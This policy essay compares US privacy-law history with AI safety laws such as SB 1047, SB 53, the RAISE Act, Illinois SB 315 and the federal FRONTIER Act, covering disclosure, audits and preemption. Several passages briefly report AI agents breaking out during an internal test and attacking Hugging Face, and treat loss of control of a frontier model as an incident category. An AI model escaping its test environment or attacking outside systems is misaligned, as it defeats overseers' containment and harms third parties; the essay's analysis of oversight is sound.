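The history of American privacy law fits this charge fairly well. The FTC asked Congress for legislation in 2000, and Congress still has not passed a general privacy law. California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 mainly let people find out what a company held about them, delete it and opt out of its sale. Virginia's law of 2021, which many other states copied, limits collection, but only to what a company reasonably needs for the purposes it has disclosed.

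Suppose the company behind a recipe app wants a list of every other app on a customer's phone. Under Virginia's rule, the company can name advertising as a purpose in its privacy policy, which makes the list relevant to a disclosed purpose. Maryland's 2024 law instead limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the product the customer asked for. A recipe app can work without the list, so disclosing the collection does not make it lawful. Maryland also bans the sale of sensitive data. Its law took effect only in October 2025, so it is too early to know whether companies collect less.

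It therefore took 24 years after the FTC's request for a state to pass a general privacy law with a limit that companies could not loosen by rewriting their notices. But that doesn't prove that notices caused the delay. In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a federal bill with limits similar to Maryland's, but the bill never reached the floor. The main disputes were over whether it should override state laws and whether it should let individuals sue. Few people in Congress argued that privacy notices already protected everyone well enough.

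Data security is a counterexample, because stronger rules followed disclosure within a few years. California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003, and the next year the state passed a law requiring businesses to protect personal data with reasonable security. Massachusetts followed its own notification law with detailed security rules, which took effect in 2010. Breach notices probably helped because they gave legislators particular failures to act on, which privacy policies full of phrases like "may collect" rarely did. If that is right, AI incident reports are more likely than safety frameworks to lead to stronger rules.

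Legislators can also fall back on disclosure after a stronger bill fails. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan describes a "retreat to notice and choice" in state bills on AI used for decisions such as hiring. A failed 2025 compromise in Colorado would have changed the structure of the state's AI law but kept its notices to individuals. Connecticut state senator James Maroney doubted that he could pass a broad bill in 2026 and planned to focus on "general transparency, just a right to know". In his case, the political defeat came first and led to the disclosure bill. Disclosure could still prolong that defeat if it satisfies enough of the people who wanted stronger rules.

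### The case for gathering evidence first

Defenders of disclosure worry that governments will write the wrong rules. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, and asked a group of scholars how the state should proceed. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended policies that generate evidence.

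They argue that companies understand their models much better than any legislature does, and that the science of testing models is immature. If a legislature writes a test into law now, developers may have to keep passing it for years after it has stopped measuring anything dangerous. If it instead makes companies disclose what they find and arranges independent checks, it can learn which dangers are real and which safeguards work before it writes binding rules. In their later Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and too late an "evidence dilemma" and present SB 53 as a way to ease it.

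This summer's attack on Hugging Face supports them. SB 1047 would have banned the release of certain dangerous models, but that ban would not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test. Legislators who have studied the attack can write a much better rule about test environments than they could have in 2024.

Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. A legislature that accepted that standard could act on a convincing test result before anyone was hurt.

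But privacy regulators had evidence too. The FTC supported its 2000 request to Congress with two surveys of websites. Congress lacked the will to act, and a third survey would not have changed that. A law meant to generate evidence works only if someone collects evidence relevant to a decision and legislators then make that decision.

SB 53 is weak on both counts so far. Legislators did not learn about the summer's incidents from the reports it requires. A state agency must recommend updates to the law's key definitions every year, but those definitions determine which companies and models the law covers, not how safe a model must be. Still, the incidents probably influenced the state's November recommendation to expand incident reporting.

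Bommasani and colleagues also warn that early choices shape later policy for a long time, citing the early internet as an example, so disclosure may not be a harmless first step. Once companies have hired compliance staff and regulators have built portals around a disclosure law, both have some interest in keeping the law as it is. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter". They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, learn more about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, but SB 53 does not require the legislature to pass any further laws.

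The people who can judge this evidence also tend to move between government and industry. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives developers' reports. The last move probably helps the state, which needs people who can understand those reports.

### From a ban on release to audits

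SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had to be able to shut the model down completely. CSIS calls this "kill switch" one of the bill's most controversial provisions and found it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

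Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost without considering where people would use them. He said he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted a law based on better evidence about where AI was heading. A year later, he signed SB 53.

| Date | Measure | Ban on releasing dangerous models | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | Yearly audit |
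| June 2025 | RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | None required |
| September 2025 | SB 53, California | No | Developer discloses any use of outside evaluators |
| March 2026 | RAISE Act, as amended | No | Developer discloses any use of outside evaluators |
| July 2026 | SB 315, Illinois | No | Yearly audit |
| September 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405, California | No | Voluntary recognition of verifiers; registry of auditors |

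In California, Newsom had already vetoed the ban on release in SB 1047 before SB 53 became law, so disclosure did not displace it. New York is better evidence for Hartzog's side. Americans for Responsible Innovation promoted the bill that New York's legislature passed as a better template than SB 53, because it required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the ban. SB 53 gave her an existing alternative that the industry could accept. Without it, she might have signed the stronger bill or vetoed it, as Newsom did in California.

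California and New York dropped audits in 2025, but Illinois adopted them less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, and California then passed its two laws on auditors. The Illinois audit depends on the earlier disclosure duties, because an auditor needs a published framework to check the company against. To this extent, disclosure has led to stronger rules.

But the Illinois auditor will check whether a developer follows its own framework, however weak that framework is. Hartzog would probably consider both the framework and the audit half measures.

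Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* similarly criticizes SB 53 for expecting companies to describe what they do without making them prove that it works. The essay says such a law would not have prevented Chernobyl but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight". It attributes the reliance on disclosure partly to politics, since disclosure requires some effort from powerful companies but does not threaten their business.

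Some of the essay's other evidence is weaker, though its central criticism doesn't depend on it. The essay notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These examples don't show that disclosure achieved nothing, because a disclosure law can reduce a problem without ending it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that SB 53 itself does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model people are already using. Newsom also said that the law "does a little, not enough".

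### What a federal law would change

A federal law could speed this sequence up or stop it. In 2025 Congress considered banning state AI legislation for ten years, then dropped the idea. That December President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS reports that his administration became more worried about safety in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House considered a process for proving such models safe before their release, but its June order let developers choose whether to give the government access to them.

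The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House, would do much of what critics wanted from SB 53. The table compares the gaps that Americans for Responsible Innovation identified with the provisions in the July version of the bill, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Missing from SB 53 | In the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Verification | Yearly compliance audits of large developers; continuing assessment of the very largest by a licensed verifier |
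| Standards | A new Commerce Department official sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days |
| Updating | The official reviews those requirements every year |
| Emergency response | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use |

The bill also comes closer to a general safety standard than any of the state laws. A verifier would have to judge whether the very largest developers reduce risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary. A first emergency order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last up to 90 days and be renewed if the Secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

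The bill would also close two gaps in the state laws. It counts loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It also defines a large developer as one that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. That would include well-funded laboratories whose sales are too low for California's test, but not those with almost no sales. The official could raise these thresholds by regulation, which would exempt more companies, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

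In return, states would lose the power to legislate on the same subjects. Under the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), no state could "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. A state's argument that "new" spares existing laws would probably fail, because the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at.

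States would keep their general laws, so California could probably continue its unfair-competition and nuisance case against OpenAI. States could also regulate how people use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and help enforce the federal law.

The three areas do not obviously include a direct limit on what a developer may release. On a plain reading, Illinois could no longer require an audit, but New York could bring back its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. A court might well reject that reading, because the bill protects state rules on the use of AI only if they put no substantive obligations on developers over how they train or release models. That condition suggests that the bill's sponsors did not expect states to impose such obligations.

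The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promises developers "a single, clear national standard". This aim is reasonable for companies that release the same model everywhere, but the three state laws are similar enough that a developer meeting the strictest version of each duty would comply almost everywhere.

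A national standard need not stop states from going further. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act let people opt out when a bank wanted to share their data with outside companies, and it allowed states to give them more protection. In 2003 California used that freedom to require banks to get permission first. The same year, California banned unsolicited advertising emails unless the recipient had agreed to them, but Congress overrode the ban before it took effect by passing the CAN-SPAM Act, which lets companies send such emails until the recipient objects.

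The FRONTIER Act follows CAN-SPAM's approach for the subjects it covers, although its own rules are much stronger. The public would be better protected than it is now if the Commerce Department wrote demanding minimum requirements, but if a later administration weakened them, no state could replace them with its own disclosure or audit rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in 2025 that a federal law can take years to amend even when most people agree that it needs changing. By contrast, Illinois improved on California's law in less than a year.

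The override is also narrower now, but it could last longer. Capitol Releases reports that the sponsors narrowed it after seven weeks of comments on their June draft, and that Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the July bill. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, but the July bill's override has no expiry date. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

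These terms may change. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Senators have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain models, though developers could challenge that decision in court. This is closer to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed two years earlier, than to SB 53. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators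 had not published a text by mid-September.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so states will probably have time to pass more laws before Congress decides whether to let them.
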